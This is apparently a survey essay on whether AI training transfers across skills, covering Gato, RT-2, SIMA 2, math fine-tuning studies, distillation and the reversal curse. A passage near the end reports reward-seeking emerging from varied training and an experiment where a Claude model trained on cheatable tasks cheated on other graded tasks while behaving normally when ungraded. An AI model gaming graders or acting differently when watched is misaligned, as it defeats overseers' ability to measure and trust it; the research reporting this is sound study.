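DeepMind's Gato was a more direct test of whether very different skills help one another. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained Gato, a single transformer with 1.2 billion weights, on 604 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, a real robot arm, image captions and conversation. It output words, button presses or joint movements depending on the context. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks.

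A model can do many tasks with one set of weights even if training on one task doesn't help it with another. To test whether training carried over between tasks, Reed and colleagues held four tasks out of training and then fine-tuned smaller versions of Gato on a few demonstrations of each. Before fine-tuning, some versions had trained on everything else, some only on tasks of the same kind, some only on text and images, and some had not been trained at all.

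Training on everything else worked best for swinging a pole upright on a cart and, by a smaller margin, for an assembly task with a simulated arm. Neither task involves images. Training on only text and images did not help with the pole and hurt performance on the assembly task. It did help in a 3D world where the agent gathers apples, perhaps because the scenes look fairly natural, but training on similar worlds alone already came close to the maximum score. On Atari boxing, the network that started from random weights beat every pretrained version.

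Reed and colleagues suggest that Atari boxing looks too different from the rest of the data. That would explain a lack of benefit better than it explains actual harm. Another proposed explanation is that the training games were too uniform. If a game always shows the same few objects in the same colours, a network can succeed by relying on details that happen to work in that game. Photographs vary in lighting, position and background, so a network trained on them has to learn what an object really looks like. This explanation fits the benefit from photographs in the apple world. If it is right, randomizing the games' appearance should improve transfer, but the Gato experiments didn't test that.

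Gato also did worse at Atari than a network of the same size trained only on Atari, beating the average human on 23 games rather than 44. Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training, so the gap may be due as much to less practice as to interference between tasks. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one network across tasks.

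Gato did better on a real robot arm, but the new task was much closer to its training. It had learned to stack red blocks on blue ones. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, along with some simulated ones, it succeeded 60 percent of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. When only the shapes were new, having trained on the other 603 tasks seemed to make little difference. On three of the five unseen sets of shapes, Gato succeeded 24.5, 50.5 and 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 23, 39.3 and 66 percent for a system trained on stacking alone.

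### Robots that start from a vision-language model

Gato learned all its tasks together, starting from random weights. Most later robot models start from a vision-language model already trained on enormous numbers of web pages and pictures. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do this by writing each robot action as a string of eight numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127" with one more for the gripper, so that the model could produce movements the same way it produced words. The robot data came from 13 robots working in an office kitchen over 17 months.

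On familiar tasks, RT-2 did no better than RT-1, a much smaller predecessor that learned from the same robot data. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and places, it succeeded about twice as often. On instructions that required knowledge from the web, such as moving a can to the person with glasses, the best version succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1. Size alone doesn't explain these gains, because a version with 5 billion weights performed very poorly when trained from scratch. Continuing to train on web data alongside the robot data also improved performance in unfamiliar situations, which Brohan and colleagues attribute to the model forgetting less of what it had learned before.

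Web training gave RT-2 knowledge of what things are and what instructions mean, but no new movements. It could infer that a rock would serve as a hammer, but it could pick up the rock only because its robot data already included picking things up.

Later systems have made more progress on transferring skills between robot bodies. π0.7, from the American start-up Physical Intelligence, starts from Google's open language model Gemma 3. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7 folded T-shirts with an 80 percent success rate on a two-armed industrial robot for which the company had collected no folding data. Experienced human operators did about as well on their first attempts with that robot. The folding skill came from other robots, so this is transfer between bodies rather than from language to movement.

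Language can, however, help a model adapt to a different robot body. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) adapts its model to a new robot by replacing a written description of the robot's arms, control speed and possible actions, with no further training.

Completely new tasks remain much harder. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, succeeded on average in 24 percent of attempts at manipulation tasks it had not trained on. On tasks it had trained on, its success rate ranged from 0 percent (placing cups) to 100 percent (taking meat off a grill). π0.7 failed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer until a person talked it through the steps. Physical Intelligence presents the coached success as a new combination of old skills, but The Decoder found a training video in which a different robot arm opens an air fryer and puts a bottle inside. Contamination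 is as much a problem in tests of robots as in tests of language models.

The newest systems from Google DeepMind are impressive, but the published figures are weak evidence of transfer. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a model that controls a humanoid robot from its feet to its fingertips. The developers had trained it specifically on every task in the launch video, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*. Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2* gives success rates of 89.6 percent for inserting parts precisely, 78.9 percent for packing tools and 36 percent for screwing in a light bulb, but does not separate familiar conditions from new ones. More relevant to transfer, a smaller version can adapt to an entirely new robot body within hours from fewer than 200 examples. Parada's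 *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced a successor in November with better dexterity, reliability and safety.

### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

Video games allow a cleaner test, because researchers can keep whole games out of training. In *SIMA 2*, SIMA Team (2025) fine-tuned a small version of Google's Gemini to play 3D games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. The model's general knowledge of games was of little use without this training. Before fine-tuning, it completed only 3.2 percent of tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro completed only 7.0 percent, even after considerable work on the prompts.

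After training, SIMA 2 could use some of that knowledge in games it had never played. In Minecraft it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1, which did not start from a language model, did so in two. SIMA 2 also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, though its gameplay training was all in English. People who had played other video games but were new to Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game, succeeded at their first attempt on roughly 19 percent of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and on 32 percent in ASKA. SIMA Team describes SIMA 2 as approaching this level but warns against a direct comparison, because people tended to fail by running out of time and SIMA 2 by exploring badly.

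Minecraft is a doubtful test of transfer to unfamiliar games, because the web is full of advice about it. ASKA, a game released in 2024, is a better test. SIMA 2 also beat SIMA 1 there, by more than 10 percentage points. The two systems also differ in training data and methods, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from language.

Gemini's knowledge also helped SIMA 2 keep learning in ASKA without human demonstrations. Gemini scored videos of SIMA 2's attempts from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts. After several rounds, its scores passed 50, the threshold for success, across a fixed list of tasks. A language model can therefore supply a reward where no automatic check exists, although here Gemini provided both the reward and the measure of improvement.

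### Whether learning to act improves language

SIMA Team found that training a Gemini model to act in games made it worse at reasoning in words, which suggests that transfer does not run equally well in both directions. The table shows how far SIMA 2's scores fell below the original Gemini model's, first after it was trained to imitate human players and then after reinforcement learning as well.

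| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

Losing 15 to 20 percent of a mathematics or science score is substantial, especially as the training mixture included ordinary Gemini data to prevent forgetting, though SIMA Team calls these losses minor. Other researchers have found that training on actions alone can destroy a model's ability to hold a conversation.

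This doesn't show that training a model to act is itself harmful, because many kinds of narrow training make a model forget, and the table compares SIMA 2 only with the original Gemini. The tests also covered code, mathematics and science, whereas practice in a 3D world seems most likely to help with questions about space and physical objects.

Training on other kinds of data can, in principle, help a network learn language. Lu and colleagues cite 2020 experiments in which an older type of network learned human language better after training on music or code. Music and code both have a structure somewhat like grammar, which a record of key presses and mouse movements may lack.

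## Whether training on mathematics improves other reasoning

Aryabumi and colleagues found in *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024) that language models pretrained on a mixture of text and code did better on natural-language reasoning questions than models pretrained on text alone. One explanation is that practice in a formal subject teaches reasoning habits that are useful elsewhere. Mathematics has become the main test of this idea because it has a huge supply of problems suited to RLVR. Whether mathematical skill transfers to other subjects also matters more now that AI systems are proving conjectures that had been open for decades.

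Adding mathematical text to pretraining has had mixed effects. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared a model pretrained on code with a version trained further on a large body of mathematical text. After both had the same conversational fine-tuning, the version trained on mathematics scored higher on six of eight tests of logic, science and common sense. Its largest gain, from 47.5 to 54.3 percent, was on science and engineering questions that include some mathematics. With another pair of models, the mathematical text raised only four of the eight scores and lowered the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, from 30.0 to 25.3 percent.

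### An audit of models trained on mathematics

Most of the debate is about training models to reason through mathematics problems after pretraining. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models trained this way and compared each with the model it had started from. They used four tests of competition mathematics, four of other reasoning (graduate science, programming, planning and medical exams), and four that needed little reasoning, including answering questions about a passage and following precise instructions.

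To summarise the results, they defined a Transferability Index (TI). For each group g, they average the relative gains on its tests:

ΔR_g = average of (R_model − R_base) / R_base

R_model is the trained model's score on a test and R_base is the score of the model it started from. The two indices compare the gains outside mathematics with the gain in mathematics:

TI_other = 100 · ΔR_other / ΔR_math

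TI_non = 100 · ΔR_non / ΔR_math

An index of 50 means that scores outside mathematics rose half as much, in relative terms, as scores in mathematics. A negative index means that scores outside mathematics fell.

Huan and colleagues list indices for nine SFT models, all of which got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, with TI_non between −3.1 and −166.3. Five of the six models trained with reinforcement learning got better at these tasks. Huan and colleagues conclude that most models that succeed in mathematics fail to transfer their gains. But nearly all the failures in these figures are on tasks that need little reasoning, and eight of the nine SFT models improved on the other reasoning tests.

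The audit does not fairly compare the two training methods. Seven of the nine SFT models started from models already tuned to follow instructions, so they had existing abilities that further training could weaken. All six reinforcement learning models started from plain pretrained models, which often do badly on such tests until they learn to answer in the expected form.

### The same questions, two ways of training

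A controlled experiment avoids this problem. Huan and colleagues trained one pretrained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. For SFT, a larger model generated solutions, and the smaller one learned to imitate those that reached the right answer. For RLVR, the smaller model generated 16 attempts at each problem, and training made the correct attempts more likely. The table gives scores in percent.

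| Test | Before | After SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
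| Spotting invented content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

RLVR raised every score, while SFT lowered six of the eight scores outside mathematics. The difference was clearest in programming, where the score rose 11 points after RLVR and fell 8 after SFT.

The scores are more informative than the index. Huan and colleagues report a TI_other of 79.6 for RLVR and 68.6 for SFT, but applying their formula to the scores gives about 84 and 86, which would make SFT slightly better. Both values come mostly from the planning test. The model started at 10.7 percent on that test, below what guessing should give on multiple-choice questions, so much of its rise to over 65 percent may come from learning to give its answer in a readable form. Without the planning test, TI_other is about 15 for RLVR and about zero for SFT.

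The index is also unstable when the gain in mathematics is small, because it divides by that gain. Another version of the model, trained to imitate solutions written without long reasoning, improved its mathematics average by less than five points and got a TI_other of 741.5.

Some of the losses after SFT probably reflect a change in how the model answers rather than lost knowledge, since a score of 2.3 percent on a test of distinguishing factual from invented content is far worse than guessing. Such a model would still be less useful, but the fault would be easier to repair than lost knowledge.

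SFT on mathematics can also transfer. Zhou and colleagues tested LIMO, a model fine-tuned on only 817 mathematics problems with long solutions that include checks and corrections. In relative terms, LIMO scored 10.2 percent higher than the model it started from on GPQA and 11.8 percent higher on a test of logical reasoning. Huan and colleagues also tested LIMO and found similar transfer, with a TI_other of 16.8, but a small loss on tasks that need little reasoning.

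Zhou and colleagues got much worse results from training on short solutions. They fine-tuned the model Mistral-7B on two collections of these solutions, mixed with ordinary conversation. One collection raised the model's score on grade-school mathematics from 40.7 to 72.4 percent, but six of the eight general reasoning scores fell with each collection. The form of the solutions therefore seems to matter as well as the training method. LIMO wrote longer answers in other fields too, and Zhou and colleagues think this is how its training helped there.

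### Whether drift explains the difference

Huan and colleagues attribute the advantage of RLVR to drift, meaning that SFT moves the model further from its pretrained state. To measure drift, they ran the same questions through the model before and after training and recorded its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces. They then reduced the activations to the two directions in which the activations varied most and calculated how far the average position had moved.

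On mathematics questions, the SFT model moved 19.2 units and the RLVR model 8.5. On tasks that need little reasoning, where the scores differed most, they moved nearly the same distance, 38.2 and 36.9. The audit doesn't support the explanation either, because it shows that this kind of drift is a poor guide to what a model has lost. An SFT model called s1.1-32B moved only 7.5 units on these tasks and had a TI_non of −36.8, while a reinforcement learning model, General-Reasoner, moved 64.8 units and had a TI_non of +38.9.

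Changes in the model's output are better evidence. Huan and colleagues asked the models to write an email telling a boss that the writer is quitting. In the RLVR model's reply, only 14 tokens ranked differently than they would have in the original model. In the SFT model's reply, 158 did, and many of them were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which the model had learned to use when deliberating over mathematics.

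RLVR probably causes less forgetting because the model learns from its own attempts, which already resemble what it would write, whereas SFT trains it to imitate another model's text. The experiment also used a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT, so larger weight changes may explain some of the difference. *The Path Not Taken* argues that RLVR also causes less forgetting because it largely preserves the directions in which a layer's weights have their largest effects, while SFT mainly changes those directions.

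### Which fields gain from training elsewhere

Training on mathematics improved performance in programming and science in the controlled experiment, but web text covers both subjects well. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of fields in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They applied RLVR to Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using 3,000 problems from one field at a time. The fields were mathematics, code, science, logic, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting a program's output without running it).

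The models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other fields. They hardly improved at logic, simulation and tables unless they trained on the same kind of problem. The simulation result is surprising because the problems are made of computer code, yet learning to write programs did little to help the models trace them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining mostly explains the difference. The models had already seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science, which training in any field could draw on, but much less of the other three.

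The benefits of training on mathematics can be narrow. Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on all six fields, and it scored 39.4 percent on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to fill in a grid. Three other models of the same size, trained with reinforcement learning mainly on mathematics and science, scored 1 percent or less. At the larger size, however, the model trained on all six fields scored 34.9 percent on a competition test, while the best mathematics-trained model scored 47.5 percent.

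Training on harder mathematics problems did not improve transfer to programming. When Cheng and colleagues removed the easier problems from training, scores rose by 2.8 to 6.3 points on three mathematics tests but fell by 9.2 points on a test of simple programming. Scores on a harder programming test barely changed.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. They used 5,000 problems from each of four fields: mathematics, science, mixed puzzles, and a logic game in which some characters always lie and the rest always tell the truth. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

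| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on a game about liars improved the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did, so most of the gain can't have come from learning mathematics. The model may have learned to write out its reasoning more fully, or just to finish with an answer the grader could read.

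The science figures point towards the second explanation. The science test was GPQA, on which random guessing scores 25 percent, and the model started at around 10 percent. Training on mathematics raised its score to 19.6 percent, still below chance, so better formatting alone could explain the whole gain. Training on science raised it to 36.9 percent, more than better formatting alone would produce.

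Yang and colleagues also trained models on two fields in succession and found that the order affected their scores. A model trained only on science scored 38.3 percent on the science test. After further training on mathematics it scored 25.4 percent, but a model trained on mathematics first and science second scored 40.8 percent. Training on science before logic also lowered the logic score, from 88.1 to 80.5 percent. When they mixed mathematics, science and logic together, the logic score rose to 95.4 percent and the science score to 40.0 percent, while the mathematics score fell by about two points. The results come from one small model, but they suggest that developers can avoid much of the interference between fields by mixing them.

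### New ability, or ability the model already had

If training on a game about liars can raise a model's mathematics score by 24 points, the model probably had most of the mathematical ability already. On this view, called elicitation, the model gains the ability in pretraining, and RLVR only makes it use that ability more consistently. Such gains still count as transfer, but they are limited by what the model learned in pretraining, so no amount of training on mathematics would much improve its reasoning in a field that pretraining barely covered.

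Experiments with uninformative rewards support this reading. Shao and colleagues, whose 2025 work is described by Cheng and colleagues, found that mathematics scores could rise substantially even when rewards were random or went to wrong answers. A random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement has to come from something the model could already do. Other researchers got large gains by training on a single problem, or with no correct answers.

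These effects are strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families. This is a problem for the evidence on transfer, because the controlled experiments of Huan, Cheng and Yang all used Qwen. Llama 3.1 did transfer well in the audit, with a TI_other of 88.5 after reinforcement learning on mathematics, so transfer isn't confined to Qwen. But one model is too few to show how much weaker transfer is in other families.

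The results on hard tests also fit elicitation. Cheng and colleagues found that training on other fields improved scores on easier mathematics and programming tests much more than on difficult ones, and made almost no difference on the hardest tests, such as the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI. They conclude that training across fields is not enough on its own to produce complex general reasoning.

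Researchers try to separate new ability from old with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can make a model much more likely to solve a problem in one attempt without enabling it to solve any problem that the original model never could. In the logic game, the model solved about 21 percent of the problems before training and 97.7 percent afterwards. This increase doesn't necessarily show a new skill. If the original model had the same chance of solving every problem, it would have solved about 98 percent of them within 16 attempts.

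Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with RLVR lose their advantage over the original models when k, the number of attempts, is large. Cheng and colleagues found the same on competition mathematics with their 7-billion-parameter model, where the original model caught up at 64 attempts. The original 32-billion-parameter model did not catch up in the range they tested. On zebra puzzles, training expanded the set of problems that models of both sizes could solve at all. The pass@k curves also shifted with the settings that control how varied a model's attempts are, so Cheng and colleagues advise against treating pass@k as an exact boundary of what a model can solve.

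RLVR changes a model's weights in a simple way. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that they could reduce the change in each weight matrix to a single direction and keep over 99 percent of the improvement in reasoning. This makes sense if training mostly brings out abilities the model already had, although a simple change to the weights could also teach it something new.

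*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) suggests a limit to elicitation. Its models first learned from records of a game about opening chests, in which a key usually works and a good player switches to another tool when it fails. When the switch made up 1 in 23 of the recorded decisions, reinforcement learning taught the models to switch in 9 out of 10 runs and closed 83 percent of the gap to perfect play. When switching was rarer in the records, reinforcement learning made the models rely even more on the key and play worse than before.

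The successful models learned a general rule, to switch methods after the usual one fails, and applied it across problems. But the reward strengthened this rule only if the models succeeded with it often enough during training. If large models behave the same way, RLVR on mathematics can spread a habit, such as checking an answer, only if pretraining has already made it fairly common.

### A shared method and a shared topic

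Transfer between two fields may depend more on shared ways of solving problems than on shared subject matter. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, tested this within mathematics. They wrote 2,000 problems with the help of an AI model, 500 for each combination of two topics and two methods. The topics were probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements). The first method is to find an invariant, a quantity that stays the same through every permitted step. The second, double counting, is to count one collection in two ways and compare the results.

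| | Probability | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Double counting | Group 3 | Group 4 |

To test a model on Group 1, the researchers fine-tuned one copy on worked solutions from Group 2, which shares Group 1's method, and another on worked solutions from Group 3, which shares Group 1's topic. They repeated this with each of the other groups as the test. Every group served once as the same-method source and once as the same-topic source, so the average difference could not come from one group being better training material.

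Across five models, training on the same method led to scores 8 to 16 percentage points higher than training on the same topic with a different method, with an average gap of 10.8. Scores were higher with same-method training in all 20 combinations of model and test group. Both kinds of training helped four of the models, but training on the same method helped much more. In the fifth, Qwen3-4B, training on the same topic lowered scores by 6.3 points on average, while training on the same method raised them by 9.9.

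A second experiment crossed number theory and geometry with two other methods. One counts the cases that fail a condition and subtracts them from the total. The other uses the pigeonhole principle, by which some box must hold at least two objects if there are more objects than boxes. Here the average advantage of a shared method was 14.3 points. In both experiments, problems on the same topic were more alike in their wording than problems with the same method, so resemblance between the questions can't explain the result. Resemblance between the worked solutions may help explain it, since two arguments that use an invariant probably share phrases as well as logic.

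This is close to Thorndike's theory that practice carries over between tasks that contain identical elements, if a method of solution counts as an element. It may also explain why practice in writing programs did so little to improve tracing them. Both tasks involve the same material, but writing a program requires finding a design that works, while tracing one requires following each step without a mistake.

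The experiment doesn't show that models identify useful methods without a cue. Each model had just been given 450 solutions that nearly all used one method, and was then tested on problems that suited that method. That is a much stronger cue than a problem-solver in a distant field would normally have. The study also kept only problems for which the intended method was the natural one, and all of them were in mathematics.

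### Learning from a teacher model

Developers often train a small model by having it learn from a stronger one. In the version that Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, studied, called on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt at a problem and the teacher grades every token. The grade is

log(teacher's probability for the token) − log(student's probability for the token)

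If the teacher assigns a word a probability of 0.6 and the student assigns it 0.2, the grade is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the word more likely. If the teacher assigns the word a lower probability than the student does, the grade is negative.

Student models can learn from a teacher model's solutions even when they are wrong. Li and colleagues trained some students on 25,000 mathematics problems that the teacher had solved in all four of its attempts, and others on 25,000 that it had failed every time. The two groups finished with nearly identical scores. Even grade-school problems gave more than 80 percent of the usual benefit. Since the students learned so much both from easy problems and from ones the teacher couldn't solve, they were evidently picking up its way of reasoning.

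That way of reasoning spread beyond the training problems. Student models trained only on English mathematics also improved at Chinese mathematics and programming, and those trained on code or science problems improved at mathematics. But the gains transferred well to other fields only when teacher and student came from the same base model. A stronger teacher from a different base model produced a much weaker student than a less capable teacher from the same one did.

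This differs from the transfer in the RLVR experiments. The teacher could already program, and the student picked up more of the teacher's behaviour by training on mathematics problems. Mathematics itself may have contributed little to the student's programming. A student can also pick up a teacher's weaknesses this way. One teacher was good at mathematics but worse at science than its student, and the student's science score fell below its starting level whether the training problems were about mathematics or science.

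The same effect makes it hard to combine specialist teachers. A developer might send mathematics problems to one teacher and programming problems to another, but Li and colleagues found that each teacher also affected the student's ability in the other's field. They also found that changing the proportions of the mixture improved some abilities at the expense of others.

### Why varied training might favour general strategies

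AI companies are betting that training on varied tasks will produce the general skill that training on mathematics alone has not. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the plan as training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments, in the hope that they learn how to make progress on any long and uncertain task. Each environment is a type of task together with the program that checks it.

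Whether training on mathematics improves other reasoning depends on which habits the training strengthens. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for studying why a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning. A trait can be any feature of a model's behaviour, such as checking its work or trying to please the grader. The framework describes the pressures that training puts on a trait as quantities that researchers can measure and compare.

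*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same question with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation for one step of training is

change in the average of s = Cov(w, s)

where s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, w is the factor by which the step multiplied that answer's probability, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when w and s tend to be high together. Suppose half of a model's answers include a check. If a step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely and the rest 0.8 times as likely, the covariance is 0.1, and the share of answers with a check rises from 50 to 60 percent. The check doesn't have to be the reason for the reward. A useless trait also spreads if it tends to appear in answers that succeed for other reasons.

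Training in a variety of environments could matter because it can reward a general strategy in all of them, but a narrow skill in only one. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 steps, split evenly among environments. Each step in a narrow skill's own environment multiplies the odds that the model uses it by 1.05, and every step multiplies the odds that the model uses a general strategy by 1.02. With two environments, each narrow skill gets 500 steps, and its odds grow more than the general strategy's. With ten, each narrow skill gets only 100 steps, and its odds grow about 130-fold, while the general strategy's grow about 400 million-fold. The general strategy would then end with higher odds than a narrow skill even if its odds had started a million times lower.

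Real training is less tidy than this, because a strategy stops growing once the model uses it nearly all the time, and few strategies help everywhere. *Physics of RL* uses a more careful toy model and finds that the rarer the general strategy is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before that strategy becomes dominant. Plotted against the strategy's starting frequency on logarithmic scales, the variety required is close to a straight line.

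The general strategy in this toy model is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader rewards and does that. Reward-seeking is as general as good reasoning, because every environment has a grader. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic also works across environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The toy model therefore gives a reason to expect varied training to produce general strategies, but it doesn't show whether they will be the ones developers want.

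*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports a case of unwanted transfer in an experiment at Anthropic. Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of the company's Claude model on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model then cheated on other graded tasks too, but behaved as usual when nothing suggested that it was being graded. This is narrower than emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code makes it behave badly in general.

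Varied training tasks are also hard to produce in some fields. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* notes that models have improved more slowly at operating ordinary computer programs than at coding, although a program can easily check whether an order went through. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model identical copies of a code repository, but can't send them all through the checkout of a real shop. Building imitation shops and email services takes a lot of labour. Models have also been trained on less data of this kind, so the difficulty of building environments isn't the only cause of the slow progress. Still, if practice at coding carried over strongly to using a computer, developers would have less need to build these environments.

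## Combining facts learned in separate documents

Training on mathematics can teach a model a way of reasoning that it applies to other subjects, but combining knowledge from two fields usually requires specific facts too. One paper might report that a drug blocks a certain enzyme, and another, in a different field, that the same enzyme drives a disease. A large language model may well have trained on both papers. Whether it can combine their findings depends on how training stores facts. Researchers study this by teaching models made-up facts.

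### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested one of the simplest inferences, that if A is B then B is A. The researchers used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For 30 of them, every training sentence gave the name first, and for another 30, every sentence gave the description first. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that a model could learn that such sentences can run either way. Each fact came in 30 wordings.

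The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and then asked it questions worded differently. The table gives the share of correct answers from the largest version, with 175 billion parameters. The last column comes from a separate test in which the prompt contained the fact.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse | Question in reverse, fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
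| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

The 50 percent is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, after training on sentences that began with Daphne Barrington's name, GPT-3 was no more likely to give that name than a random one when asked who directed the film. Neither smaller versions nor a version trained on 40,000 documents did better.

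GPT-3 could reverse any fact in its prompt, so the problem lies in how training stores facts. Berglund and colleagues suggest that a training step on "A is B" changes the network's representation of A so that it leads to B. The step doesn't need to change the representation of B, because the model didn't have to predict A from B.

Real facts show a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name 79 percent of the parents of 1,000 celebrities. Given one of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time, even with ten attempts. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and its training may have discouraged answers about private individuals. However, Llama models without that kind of training were also much better at naming the parent than the child. People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, but Berglund and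 colleagues know of no human effect as stark.

The reversal curse depends on the training method, so better methods might remove it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) tested GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text. GLM scored about 80 percent on a reversal test where Llama scored zero, and a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues at Meta trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order but names left intact (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024). These models were far better at reversal than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computing.

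### Inferring a fact that no document states

Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from facts learned in training that do not appear in the prompt. Reversal is very easy for people, but models sometimes succeed at cases that look much harder.

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between well-known cities and five hidden cities, which were identified only by code names such as City 50337. The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised. There were about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, and none revealed which city it was.

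The researchers then asked which city each code name stood for, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. Ten fine-tuned models answered correctly 56 percent of the time on average. Guessing at random among the five cities would be right 20 percent of the time, and the prompt did not list them. The models could also use what they had inferred to answer other questions. When asked what people eat in City 50337, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57 percent.

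After training on inputs and outputs of unnamed arithmetic functions, GPT-3.5 could write the Python definition of most simple ones, including x + 883, but it struggled with functions that multiply and then add. On questions that required composing two functions, it beat the baseline by only 6 percent. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, so the ability to combine separately learned facts may grow with scale, although the two models could also differ in ways other than size.

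In a version without names, each training example used one of two functions, chosen at random, and the text did not indicate which one or that there were two. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. They identified the right pair of functions more often than the baseline but still failed most of the time.

Every example about Paris contained the words "City 50337", so all the evidence was attached to one label. Two research fields may use different terms for the same thing, or have no term for what they share, in which case their papers are more like the version without names than the distance examples.

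### Questions with two steps

The distances all described one place, but a link between two literatures is more often a chain, in which one fact leads from A to B and another from B to C. Researchers call a question about such a chain a two-hop question, for example "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" To answer it, a model has to find that Russ is married to Hay, whom the question doesn't mention, and then that Hay was born in Showing, an invented city.

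A model that uses chain of thought can write "Russ is married to Hay" and continue from there, but one that must answer at once has to make both steps in a single pass through its layers.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, compared the two conditions on 693 invented chains of this kind. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the individual facts from every chain. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without the intermediate step, so that the models could learn the procedure. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions from the other 243 chains.

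The models answered these new questions well when they used a chain of thought. Without one, all four performed at chance, even though they recalled the individual facts. The researchers could measure probabilities for only two of the models, Llama and Qwen, and neither assigned the right city a higher probability than a city taken from a different question.

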